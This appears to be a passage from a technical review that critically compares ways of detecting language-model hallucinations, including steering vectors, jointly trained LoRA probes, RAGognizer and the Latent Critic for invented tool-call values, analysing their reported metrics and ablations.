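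On TruthfulQA with LLaMA, TSV trained on 32 labels beat the passive probe by 6 points and came within 1.3 points of TSV trained on all the labels. Its lead over the probe almost disappears on TriviaQA, and with Qwen the probe is ahead. TriviaQA is the largest of the datasets and gave the probe more than 7,000 labels to learn from. That can explain at most part of the result, because TSV's lead on TriviaQA is fairly small even when both methods have every label. The unedited hidden states may already separate these answers well enough that editing them helps less.

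In addition to the 32 labelled examples, Park and colleagues set aside 100 question-answer pairs for validation and used them to choose the layer for each dataset. A user who followed the same procedure on TruthfulQA would therefore need 132 labels, which is still far fewer than the about 500 used for the passive probe.

The test set contains about 200 answers, from a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. With so few, the choice of questions adds a standard error of roughly 3 points to any one AUROC. The paper's 0.2-point margin of error covers only variation between random seeds. The gap between two methods varies less because both are tested on the same questions, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one method is better.

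The scores also depend on how truthfulness is judged. In the main results, an answer counts as truthful if software rates it similar enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA with LLaMA fell to 0.751, and the passive probe's fell to 0.707.

Larger models didn't consistently give better results. On LLaMA-3.1-70B, TSV scored 0.766 on TruthfulQA and 0.750 on SciQ, well above the passive probe (0.702 and 0.584) but below its own scores on the 8-billion-parameter model. On Qwen-2.5-14B, it beat the probe only slightly on TruthfulQA (0.836 against 0.831), although its SciQ score rose to 0.897.

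A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA itself. That drop is small compared with those of the probes in the previous section, but this is a fairly mild out-of-distribution test, since both datasets consist of short questions with short answers. Park and colleagues didn't test long answers, but they suggest splitting a long text into short question-answer pairs and checking each one.

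### Layer, strength and number of parameters

The edit worked best between layers 4 and 10 of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and its benefit gradually declined in later layers. This fits the account of nonlinear steps, because fewer of those steps follow a later edit. Within a layer, it made little difference whether the researchers added the vector to the residual stream, the attention output or the feed-forward output.

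The best of the five strengths tested, from 0.1 to 10, was λ = 5. Training could in principle offset a smaller λ by making v longer, but 40 passes over a small dataset may be too few for that. Too large a λ does damage by making all hidden states point in nearly the same direction. Transformer layers rescale each hidden state before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are only about 5 degrees apart.

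Park and colleagues also trained two larger edits the same way. One was a LoRA adapter, which the next section explains. The other, LoReFT, trains a change within a small subspace of the hidden state. For LLaMA, TSV trains about 4,000 numbers, LoReFT 32,000 and LoRA 3.4 million. On TruthfulQA, TSV scored 0.842, LoReFT 0.775 and LoRA 0.836. On TriviaQA, TSV scored 0.840, LoReFT 0.760 and LoRA 0.820. TSV also came first with Qwen, by 1.4 points over LoRA on TruthfulQA and by half a point over LoReFT on TriviaQA.

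With a few dozen labels, an adapter with a thousand times as many parameters as TSV did no better. But the researchers designed the training scheme for TSV and tuned its settings on TruthfulQA with LLaMA, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an adapter would do with thousands of labels and a training scheme designed for it.

### How much the edit adds

To find out what the vector contributes, Park and colleagues removed it and trained only the prototypes on the labelled answers. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.522, almost the same as guessing. Adding the vector, still without pseudo-labels, raised it to 0.809. They take this gain of 28.7 points as evidence that reshaping the hidden states is critical.

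Comparing against 0.522 is a poor way to measure what the edit adds, because other methods score far higher on the same unedited model. The passive probe reached 0.782, though it had more labels. Contrast-consistent search scored 0.664 with no labels, and HaloScope, a detector that learns mainly from unlabelled answers, scored 0.706. The unedited hidden states therefore hold a usable signal that the prototypes missed.

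The published settings may explain this result. Training uses batches of up to 128 answers, so 32 labelled answers fit into a single batch and each pass updates the prototypes once. After 20 passes, their random starting values still have a weight of about 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. Without the vector, the detector would then score answers along a largely random direction, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5 almost regardless of what the hidden states contained. Adding the vector lets gradient descent move the hidden states towards the prototypes, whatever their direction. If this is right, the ablation mostly shows that the prototypes can't work on their own under this training scheme.

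The two fully labelled columns of the table give a fairer estimate because both methods use the same labels. There, TSV beats the passive probe by 7.3 points on TruthfulQA with LLaMA, and by between 2.2 and 15.2 points across all eight rows. Even these margins may not be due to the edit alone, since the two methods also use different classifiers and the passive probe ran with its default settings. The missing control is a carefully tuned probe on unedited states with the same 32 labels, pseudo-labels and choice of layers.

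A passive probe's score depends a lot on who runs it. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) reports a score of 59.7 out of 100 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on Qwen-2.5-7B and TruthfulQA, while Park and colleagues report 81.7. That 22-point difference is larger than any margin in the table. Differences in labels, prompts and training details could all contribute.

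TSV did less well in an outside rerun. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) compared several detectors on four datasets by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, TSV averaged 0.707 and the passive probe 0.739. Most of the gap came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where TSV scored 0.615 and the probe 0.700. The probe was also slightly ahead on a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, while TSV was slightly ahead on Mistral-7B.

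This wasn't an exact replication. The researchers trained the vector on 2,000 examples and replaced the prototypes with a small neural network. They also fixed TSV's layer for each model but used validation data to choose the passive probe's layer. Still, the result makes it doubtful that TSV has a reliable advantage when labels are plentiful. TSV's most attractive feature is that it needs few labels, and neither paper tests a good passive probe with that few.

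### The same device for machine-written text

Liang and Li come closer to a proper control, although on a different task, detecting machine-written text. Their detector, Steer-to-Detect, reads the text with a frozen "observer" model. It adds a trained vector at layer 11 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages the hidden states of the last quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers, and compares the result with one prototype for human text and one for machine text. Training uses 512 pairs of human-written and machine-written texts, without pseudo-labels.

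Liang and Li compared Steer-to-Detect with three ordinary classifiers trained on the same averaged hidden states without the vector. The test texts were human-written documents that newer models such as GPT-5.4 had revised to different degrees. When the models had edited about half of the sentences and the text came from a model not used in training, Steer-to-Detect had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.88 for the best of the three. When they had edited every sentence, the scores were 0.97 and 0.96. On half-edited text from the same model as the training data, a small neural network detected more of the machine-edited documents than Steer-to-Detect, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.44 at a 1% false positive rate. Liang and Li point out that some of Steer-to-Detect's advantage of 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC could come from its different classifier.

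The method also depends heavily on the observer. On an easier set of texts, the average AUROC was 0.996 with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.999 with the small, older OPT-2.7B, but only 0.765 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.685 with Mistral-7B. Liang and Li argue that a vector can amplify a difference already present in the hidden states but does little when the two classes are thoroughly mixed. However, they used the same settings for every observer, so a different layer or a stronger edit might fix some of the failures. They recommend trying each candidate model on a small validation set before relying on it.

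## Training an adapter together with a probe

A steering vector adds the same numbers to every hidden state at its layer, whereas a LoRA adapter adds numbers that depend on its input and can do so in every layer below the probe. When Obeso and colleagues trained adapters together with a linear probe, AUROC rose in all eight of their main comparisons, usually by 3 to 5 points. The adapters also change what the model writes, but the right penalty during training nearly removes this effect.

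### How a LoRA adapter works

Most of a transformer's weights belong to large matrices. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W₀ frozen and added the product of two much thinner matrices:

output = W₀x + BAx

A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. A therefore reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns them into a full-length vector. A fixed factor scales the added term.

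Suppose the input x has two numbers, the adapter has rank 1, A is the row (1, −1) and B is the column (0, 2). For the input (1.5, 0.5), Ax is 1 and the adapter adds (0, 2). For (0.5, 0.5), Ax is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. A steering vector would add the same vector for both inputs.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that size holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Each layer has several such matrices, so the adapters for a whole network can add up to millions of numbers.

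Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the network at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, developers can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its original speed. If they want to switch the adapter on only for detection, they have to keep BA separate from W₀.

### Training the layers below the probe

An ordinary probe learns from its errors by changing only its weights w and its constant b. But each error also shows how the hidden state would have to change for the probe to do better. If a token's label is y (1 for hallucinated, 0 for sound) and the probe's score is p, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the hidden state is

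(p − y)w

The toy probe with w = (2, −1) gave one token a score of about 0.25. If that token was hallucinated, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is −0.75 × (2, −1) = (−1.5, 0.75). The loss falls in the opposite direction, so it would be lower if the first number in the hidden state were larger and the second smaller. Training can't change the hidden state in a frozen network, but with adapters below the probe, it passes the gradient down through the layers and adjusts every A and B.

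The same A and B process every token, so training can't adjust each hidden state individually. It can lower the loss across the whole dataset only by making A and B respond to features that hallucinated tokens tend to have and sound ones don't.

Like a steering vector, an adapter needs nonlinear steps between it and the probe. If it acted on the hidden state immediately before the probe, the score would depend on w·(h + BAh). This equals (w + AᵀBᵀw)·h, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, so the result would be a linear probe with different weights. Any gain in linear separability has to come from adapters in earlier layers, which can change which preceding tokens a layer draws on and what its feed-forward network computes. Obeso and colleagues attach the probe at 95% of the network's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, so nearly all the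 layers are available for adapters.

### Labels and losses for invented details

The probe scores every token as the model writes, so it needs training labels for tokens rather than for whole answers. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Training treats both unsupported and unverifiable items as hallucinated, so some items labelled as hallucinations may be true but obscure.

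The full training set has about 25,000 answers from five models, including some short answers to trivia questions. Labelling a long answer costs about $0.70, so labelling the roughly 22,000 long ones would have cost about $15,000. Training the LoRA probe for the 8-billion-parameter model takes less than two hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor.

The median labelled phrase in Llama-3.1-8B's answers is five tokens long. Some are much longer because an error may be in how real things are related, rather than in a single invented name. For example, in "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real even if the election never happened.

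Even in a short phrase, the label usually covers more than the error. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, all the tokens get the label "hallucinated", although perhaps only the final "02" is incorrect. Training every token to match its label would teach the probe to flag "born" and "in". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

L_probe = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

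BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p for a hallucinated label and −log(1 − p) for a sound one. The left-hand sum runs over all tokens. Its weight aᵢ is 10 inside a labelled phrase and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber the labelled ones. The right-hand sum runs over labelled phrases and uses only the highest token score in each.

Suppose the date is wrong, and "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.20 + 0.11 = 5.91, nearly all of it from tokens that contain no error. The loss on the phrase's maximum is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the date were correct, the same maximum of 0.9 would give a loss of 2.30, and training would lower every high score in the phrase.

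During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss dominates at the start, when a signal from every token makes learning more stable, and the phrase loss dominates later. By the end, scores on words outside the labelled phrases no longer affect the probe's loss. The main tests also score only the labelled phrases, so a user who highlighted every high-scoring token might see false alarms that the published results leave out.

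### Detection with and without the adapter

The table compares the LoRA probe with a linear probe on the unedited model. LongFact prompts require long, detailed factual answers, HealthBench consists of medical questions, and MATH of maths problems. Neither HealthBench nor MATH was in the training data. The recall figures are for a false positive rate of 10%.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
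|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.588 | 0.680 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.574 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LongFact | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
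| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.648 |

On long answers, the adapter raises recall by 6 to 10 points, but the LoRA probe still misses about three in ten hallucinated details. The 10% false alarm rate applies to each correct detail, so an answer with 30 correct details would contain three false alarms on average.

The high scores on TriviaQA come from an easier test. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which removes the borderline cases. Even on these questions, the linear probe on the 8B model scored lower than plain token entropy (0.918 against 0.938), and it scored higher than entropy only with the adapter.

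The only decline is on MATH with the 70B model, where recall fell from 0.688 to 0.648 although AUROC rose slightly. The test has 500 problems, and recall is measured only on wrong solutions. If the model got a quarter of the problems wrong, the fall would be five solutions, which could easily be chance. Still, MATH is the test least like the training data. It has no labelled names or dates, and a solution's score is the highest score of any token in it.

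The gain on long answers also appeared in three other models, which had only 2,000 training answers each. On LongFact, the adapter raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.873 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.838 to 0.895 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.848 to 0.889 for Mistral-Small-24B. LoRA probes transfer well to text written by other models.

The method is less certain to transfer to other kinds of task. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that it performed close to chance on news summaries and long biomedical answers, where it was no more robust than a plain probe on a middle layer.

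These comparisons don't show how much of the gain requires changing the network, because a more flexible classifier on the unedited hidden states might achieve some of it. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on frozen Qwen2.5-7B states with data from the same project. At a 10% false positive rate, its recall was 1 to 4 points higher than a linear probe's on three long-form datasets, a smaller gain than the adapter's. But they scored single tokens instead of phrases. Their AUROC and accuracy columns are also identical to four decimals in every row, which suggests a reporting error. Comparing the two methods directly on the same phrases would be more informative than either set of results.

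There is better evidence that adding an adapter doesn't by itself improve detection. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to answer questions, without a loss term for detection, and then fitted linear probes to the changed networks. On TriviaQA, the probes' AUROC rose for all three models, from 0.809 to 0.864 in the best case. On NQ-Open, another question set, it fell for all three, by 3 to 5 points. Fine-tuning a model on a task can therefore make its errors easier or harder to detect.

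The form of the detector's output also seems to matter. Obeso and colleagues asked models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. On long answers, the replies had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68. Training LoRA adapters to give the correct "Yes" or "No" reply improved this only marginally, although the researchers warn that a better prompt or training set might have helped more.

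### Keeping the model's behaviour unchanged

The probe's loss doesn't reward good writing, so Obeso and colleagues add their penalty for changing the text as a second term:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

They tried two versions of L_reg. One is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. For one position in the text, it is

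KL = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

where p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) the adapted one. If the original model gives two candidates a 50% chance each and the adapted model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005. A shift to 72% and 28% gives about 0.10.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROC measured on LongFact. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's on a set of difficult prompts, so 50% means no overall preference.

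| Setting | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapter | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

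Without a KL penalty, the adapter lowers the model's MMLU accuracy by 7.5 points and makes its answers noticeably worse. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, the KL divergence falls to 0.0046 and MMLU accuracy is no lower than the original model's. AUROC drops by only 0.4 points, so the probe keeps about nine-tenths of its advantage over the linear probe.

Most of the main detection results come from a different setting, the next-token loss at λ = 0.01. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained this way loses about two-thirds of its comparisons with the original. The difference in AUROC between the settings is small on LongFact, so the published scores are still a fair guide to what a LoRA probe can do there with less damage to the model's outputs. Obeso and colleagues don't report the same check for the 70B model or the other datasets.

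Raising λ for the KL penalty steadily lowers divergence and slightly lowers AUROC, so a developer can choose the trade-off that suits the application. The next-token loss is less predictable, and raising its λ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased divergence. This loss rewards the model for predicting the training texts, and a model can get better at that while drifting away from its old behaviour elsewhere. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty.

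The 52.8% win rate is probably not a real improvement. At λ = 0.9999, where the adapted model should be almost identical to the original, the win rate was 46.3%, with a 90% confidence interval that excludes 50%. Differences of a few points therefore seem to arise even when the model has barely changed.

Some weakly penalised adapters also made the models' answers more cautious. When asked about a referee, Llama-3.3-70B confidently named the wrong person. With the adapter, it still gave a wrong answer but added that it couldn't confirm it. When asked to solve an anagram, the original model answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which has the wrong letters, while the adapted model replied that it couldn't solve it. When a user asked about collagen for arthritis, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B described several studies and then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them.

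These are selected examples, and Obeso and colleagues call the finding anecdotal. They saw the effect only when they attached the probe to the last layer, which may help explain it. The hidden state that the probe reads there also produces the next token, so an adapter that makes the state at an invented name different can directly change what follows the name. This explanation would fit the referee and collagen answers, in which the doubt comes after the invention, but nobody has tested it.

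### Joint training on retrieved documents

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) also trains adapters and a detector together, but its training is meant to change what the model writes. The paper covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. An answer is hallucinated if those passages don't support it.

The RAGognize dataset has 18,492 responses, one from each of four older open models to each of 4,623 prompts. The questions are built from facts on Wikipedia whose sources date from after 23 May 2024, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Half of the prompts leave out the passage with the answer and include only similar ones, so the right response is to decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens in the responses.

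Unlike the LoRA probe, which is linear and reads a layer near the top, the RAGognizer detector uses a three-layer neural network that reads the middle layer. Its adapters have rank 32. The training loss is the equally weighted sum of the next-token loss and the token-level detection loss, computed only on the response tokens.

Joint training made hallucinated tokens easier to separate from other tokens. At the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for this separation rose from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on reference answers without a detection loss did not improve separation in Llama-2-7B and worsened it in Llama-3.1-8B. This agrees with the mixed results for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

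Ridder and colleagues also compared RAGognizer directly with a LoRA probe. The table gives the AUROC for single tokens and for whole answers. An answer's score is the highest score among its tokens.

| Dataset and level | RAGognizer | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|
| RAGognize, tokens | 0.933 | 0.700 |
| RAGTruth, tokens | 0.903 | 0.701 |
| HDM-Bench, tokens | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| RAGognize, answers | 0.949 | 0.833 |
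| RAGTruth, answers | 0.874 | 0.781 |
| HDM-Bench, answers | 0.727 | 0.763 |
| HaluEval, answers | 0.904 | 0.949 |

RAGognizer has an advantage in the RAGognize rows because it trained on a separate part of that dataset. Its lead on RAGTruth is more impressive, because it did not train on any of that dataset. On the other two datasets, which neither detector had trained on, the LoRA probe was level or slightly ahead. The detectors also used different base models, Qwen3-4B for RAGognizer and Llama-3.1-8B for the LoRA probe.

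Much of the difference probably comes from what each detector was trained to detect. The LoRA probe learned from facts checked on the web, and RAGognizer from passages in the prompt. On a set of questions about popular Wikipedia subjects, RAGognizer scored higher when the prompt contained a passage that contradicted what the model had learned (0.938 against 0.851). With no passage, the LoRA probe scored slightly higher (0.723 against 0.693).

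Preserving the model's ability to write made RAGognizer only slightly worse at detecting hallucinations. When Ridder and colleagues dropped next-token prediction and trained Qwen3-4B only to detect, its AUROC on RAGognize tokens rose from 0.927 to 0.931. Moving the detector to the last layer raised it to 0.937. The same two changes helped a much smaller model, Gemma-3-270M, more, raising its AUROC from 0.783 to 0.815 and then to 0.835. A small network may have less capacity for both tasks.

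Joint training reduced hallucinations much more in Llama-2-7B, which was unusually bad at this task, than in Qwen3-4B, a much newer model. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 57.0% of its responses before joint training and 13.3% afterwards. Much of this drop came from learning to decline to answer, which it did in 23% of cases before training and 45% after. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Its hallucination rate on answerable questions also fell, from 43.0% to 15.5%. Qwen3-4B's overall rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

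Ridder and colleagues attribute the improvement to better separation of hidden states, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The two versions of Llama-2-7B probably trained on different texts, because the one without a detection loss learned from reference answers, while the detection loss needs token labels, which exist only for model-written responses. Repeating the joint training on the same responses without the detection loss would show how much of the improvement came from the texts.

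They also didn't test the adapted models on anything unrelated to hallucination. An evaluator rated 98.4% of the adapted Llama-2-7B's responses as well formed, down from 99.9%, but that rating wouldn't reveal a loss of knowledge or reasoning ability like the one Obeso and colleagues measured on MMLU. The equal weighting of the two losses is somewhat reassuring because it resembles the next-token setting at λ = 0.5, which left MMLU accuracy intact.

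## An adapter that names the unsupported part

A probe's score can stop a tool call, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the call. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a LoRA adapter, the Latent Critic, to write a short verdict that names the fields whose values the user never gave. On calls written by Qwen3-4B, the adapter detected these values with an AUROC of 0.966, which fell to 0.925 on an out-of-distribution test. It did much worse out of distribution on calls written by a second base model.

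Small models invent values often enough to matter. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested nine open-weight models on requests for medical imaging and biomedical software. Depending on the model and its settings, 5.5% to 19.7% of calls contained at least one invented value, usually a setting, option or file path. When a request left out a required value, the models invented it in up to 62.1% of cases.

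### One flight booking, step by step

In a variant of the earlier Sydney flight booking, the user also names Melbourne as the origin but still hasn't given a date. The base model writes a call with the date 26 March 2027.

While the base model writes, the software runs the same tokens through the network a second time with the adapter switched on. This second pass also predicts a next token at every step, but the software discards those predictions, so the call is exactly what the base model would have written alone.

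When the call is complete, the software appends a trigger token to mark where the verdict should begin. The adapted network then writes "ungrounded: date". The other verdicts are "ok" and "wrong tool", for a tool that doesn't suit the user's goal. If the model has invented several values, the verdict lists them all. In one example, a user asked only to schedule a project meeting with Sarah, and the Critic flagged the date, time and duration.

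Obeso and colleagues needed a penalty to stop their adapter from changing the model's answers. The Critic doesn't need one, because the unmodified base model writes everything the user sees. However, this means the software has to process every token twice.

### Training on the verdict alone

The adapter has rank 64 and changes the four matrices that each layer uses for attention. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it on 16,000 examples from simulated conversations, which took 3 to 5 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The loss is

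L = −Σ log p(token)

and the sum covers only the trigger token and the verdict. If the adapted network gives "ungrounded" a probability of 0.9 and "date" a probability of 0.8, those two words add 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 to the loss. The conversation and the call add nothing.

Training still affects how the adapter processes the call, because the trigger token draws information from earlier tokens through attention. In each attention head, every token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that the trigger token gives to token i is

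exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

where q is the trigger token's query and the sum runs over all the tokens it can draw on. The head then averages their value vectors using these weights.

Suppose the trigger token can attend to only two tokens, "Sydney" and the invented date, whose value vectors are the single numbers 0 and 1. If q·k is 1 for both, each gets half the weight and the trigger token receives 0.5. If the adapter changes the date's key to raise its q·k to 3, the date's weight and the value the trigger token receives both rise to 0.88. This makes the correct verdict easier to write, so training reinforces the change even though the loss never scores the date itself.

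When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also trained the adapter to predict the call, its accuracy on ungrounded calls dropped by 8%. They argue that learning to write the call uses up capacity that the adapter needs to judge it. The drop may also come from an imbalance in the loss, since a verdict typically has only two to five tokens and a call usually has many more.

Removing the trigger token, so that the verdict directly followed the call, lowered accuracy by 22%. The researchers attribute this to the adapter being unable to judge a call well while it is still helping to construct it. A simpler possibility is that the trigger unambiguously marks the end of the call, whereas a closing bracket can also end a list inside it. The paper doesn't report the scores behind these two drops or how much accuracy varies between training runs.

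It also doesn't test whether the adapter needs to process the call at all before the trigger. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) built adapters for other tasks that switch on only at a trigger sequence. These adapters reuse the key and value vectors that the base model computed for the earlier text, so they don't need a second pass over it. This could make them less capable than ordinary adapters, which can store useful information in earlier tokens for later ones to use. They did sometimes need a higher rank.

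But the late adapters were not consistently less accurate than ordinary LoRA, and the median difference across seven tasks and four models was zero. One of the other tests, deciding whether a set of documents contains the answer to a user's question, is fairly close to the Critic's job. On that test, the late adapter had a weighted F1 of 82.2 against ordinary LoRA's 77.4 on one dataset, and 86.2 against 86.1 on another. The Critic's second pass may therefore be unnecessary.

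### How well it detects invented values

The table gives the AUROC for detecting ungrounded calls. The in-distribution tests use tools that weren't in the training data but come from the same collection of scenarios. The out-of-distribution tests use ToolAlpaca, a separate collection based on real-world tools. The external judge is another language model, Qwen3.5-4B, which Vijayvargiya and Lokesh fine-tuned on the same examples to write the same verdicts. They reported the entropy-based scores only for Qwen3-4B.

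| Detector | Qwen3-4B, in distribution | Qwen3-4B, out of distribution | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, in distribution | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 | – | – |
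| Semantic entropy probe | 0.548 | 0.499 | – | – |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. The Critic and the judge had to distinguish ungrounded calls from both sound and wrong-tool calls, while the other detectors only had to distinguish them from sound calls. Wrong-tool calls might be easy to distinguish from ungrounded ones, which would raise the Critic's score. The in-distribution test for Qwen3-4B had 303 calls, of which 126 were sound, 106 ungrounded and 71 wrong-tool. Even if the Critic ranked every wrong-tool call perfectly, an overall AUROC of 0.966 would require an AUROC of about 0.947 for distinguishing ungrounded calls from sound ones, still far above the linear probe's 0.782.

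The judge is a much stronger competitor. It ranks calls well, but its written verdicts are too lenient. It flagged only 58.5% of the ungrounded calls, compared with 84.9% for the Critic, and its flags were slightly less precise. It might catch some of the missed cases if calls were flagged by setting a threshold on the probability it gives to "ungrounded" instead of using its written verdict.

I don't think this comparison tests reading the residual stream against reading surface text, although Vijayvargiya and Lokesh present it that way.

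The adapted network computes its hidden states from the conversation and the call, which is the same text the judge reads. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B with the adapter built in would reach the same verdict on the finished call. The result shows that a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B checks Qwen3-4B's calls better than a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B does. Having each model check the other's calls would show whether sharing weights with the model that wrote the call helps. A much larger judge might also do better, but it would cost more to run.

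The Critic's F1 on ungrounded calls fell from 0.870 in distribution to 0.670 out of distribution, a much larger drop than in AUROC. The paper attributes part of this to ungrounded calls being rarer in ToolAlpaca, where they make up 20.7% of calls, compared with 35.0% in distribution. When hallucinations are rarer, the same false positive rate produces more false alarms for each one caught. But if the Critic had kept its in-distribution recall and false positive rate, its F1 would still have been about 0.82, so rarity explains only about a quarter of the drop.

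### How often it names the right field

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh report that the Critic localises errors with an exact-match accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 70.6% for the judge. The judge flagged only 58.5% of ungrounded calls, so these figures can't be the share of ungrounded calls for which each detector named the right fields.

They do match a count over all 303 calls, with 254 exactly correct verdicts for the Critic and 214 for the judge. That count would include sound calls, for which the correct verdict is just "ok". Correct "ok" and "wrong tool" verdicts make up 184 of the Critic's 254. If this reading is right, the Critic listed exactly the right fields for the other 70, or about two-thirds of the 106 ungrounded calls. An inexact list can still help if it includes one of the invented values, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

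### A second base model

On calls by Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a model trained specifically for tool use, the Critic again beat the linear probe. It led the judge by only about 2 points on each test, less than the standard error of either score. The in-distribution test was also small. Its published precision and recall are consistent with a set of 109 calls, 30 of them ungrounded. Counted as before, the Critic listed exactly the right fields for 14 of the 30 and the judge for 17.

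On out-of-distribution tool calls, the Critic's AUROC fell to 0.649 and the judge's to 0.630. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh suggest that the internal signal weakens when the base model handles unfamiliar tools poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge doesn't use xLAM's hidden states and did no better. Something about these calls or their labels probably makes them hard for any detector of this size trained on this data.

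The way xLAM was trained could also contribute. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect incorrect tool calls by a range of models. Among models of about 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was about 5 points lower on models fine-tuned for tool use, including xLAM-2-8B, than on general-purpose models. But in Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's in-distribution tests, the linear probe did better on xLAM than on Qwen3-4B, so this explanation doesn't fit well either.

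The Critic transferred well to new tools for one of the two base models and poorly for the other, so it is hard to predict how well a Critic for a third model would transfer.

### Calls that it misjudges

The Critic's verdict is unreliable when the base model gets stuck in a loop and keeps generating text. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute this to chaotic hidden states, but it may also be because long, repetitive calls are unlike most of the training data. On the longest tenth of Qwen3-4B's calls, the AUROC for separating sound calls from all faulty ones was 0.865, compared with 0.955 to 0.980 across the four length groups. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 31 calls.

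The Critic also sometimes accepts a value when the user specified only part of it. If the user says "2 PM" and the tool needs a full date and time, the base model may copy the time correctly and invent the date in the same field. This error is easy to overlook because part of the value came from the user. Separate fields for date and time might make it easier to catch.

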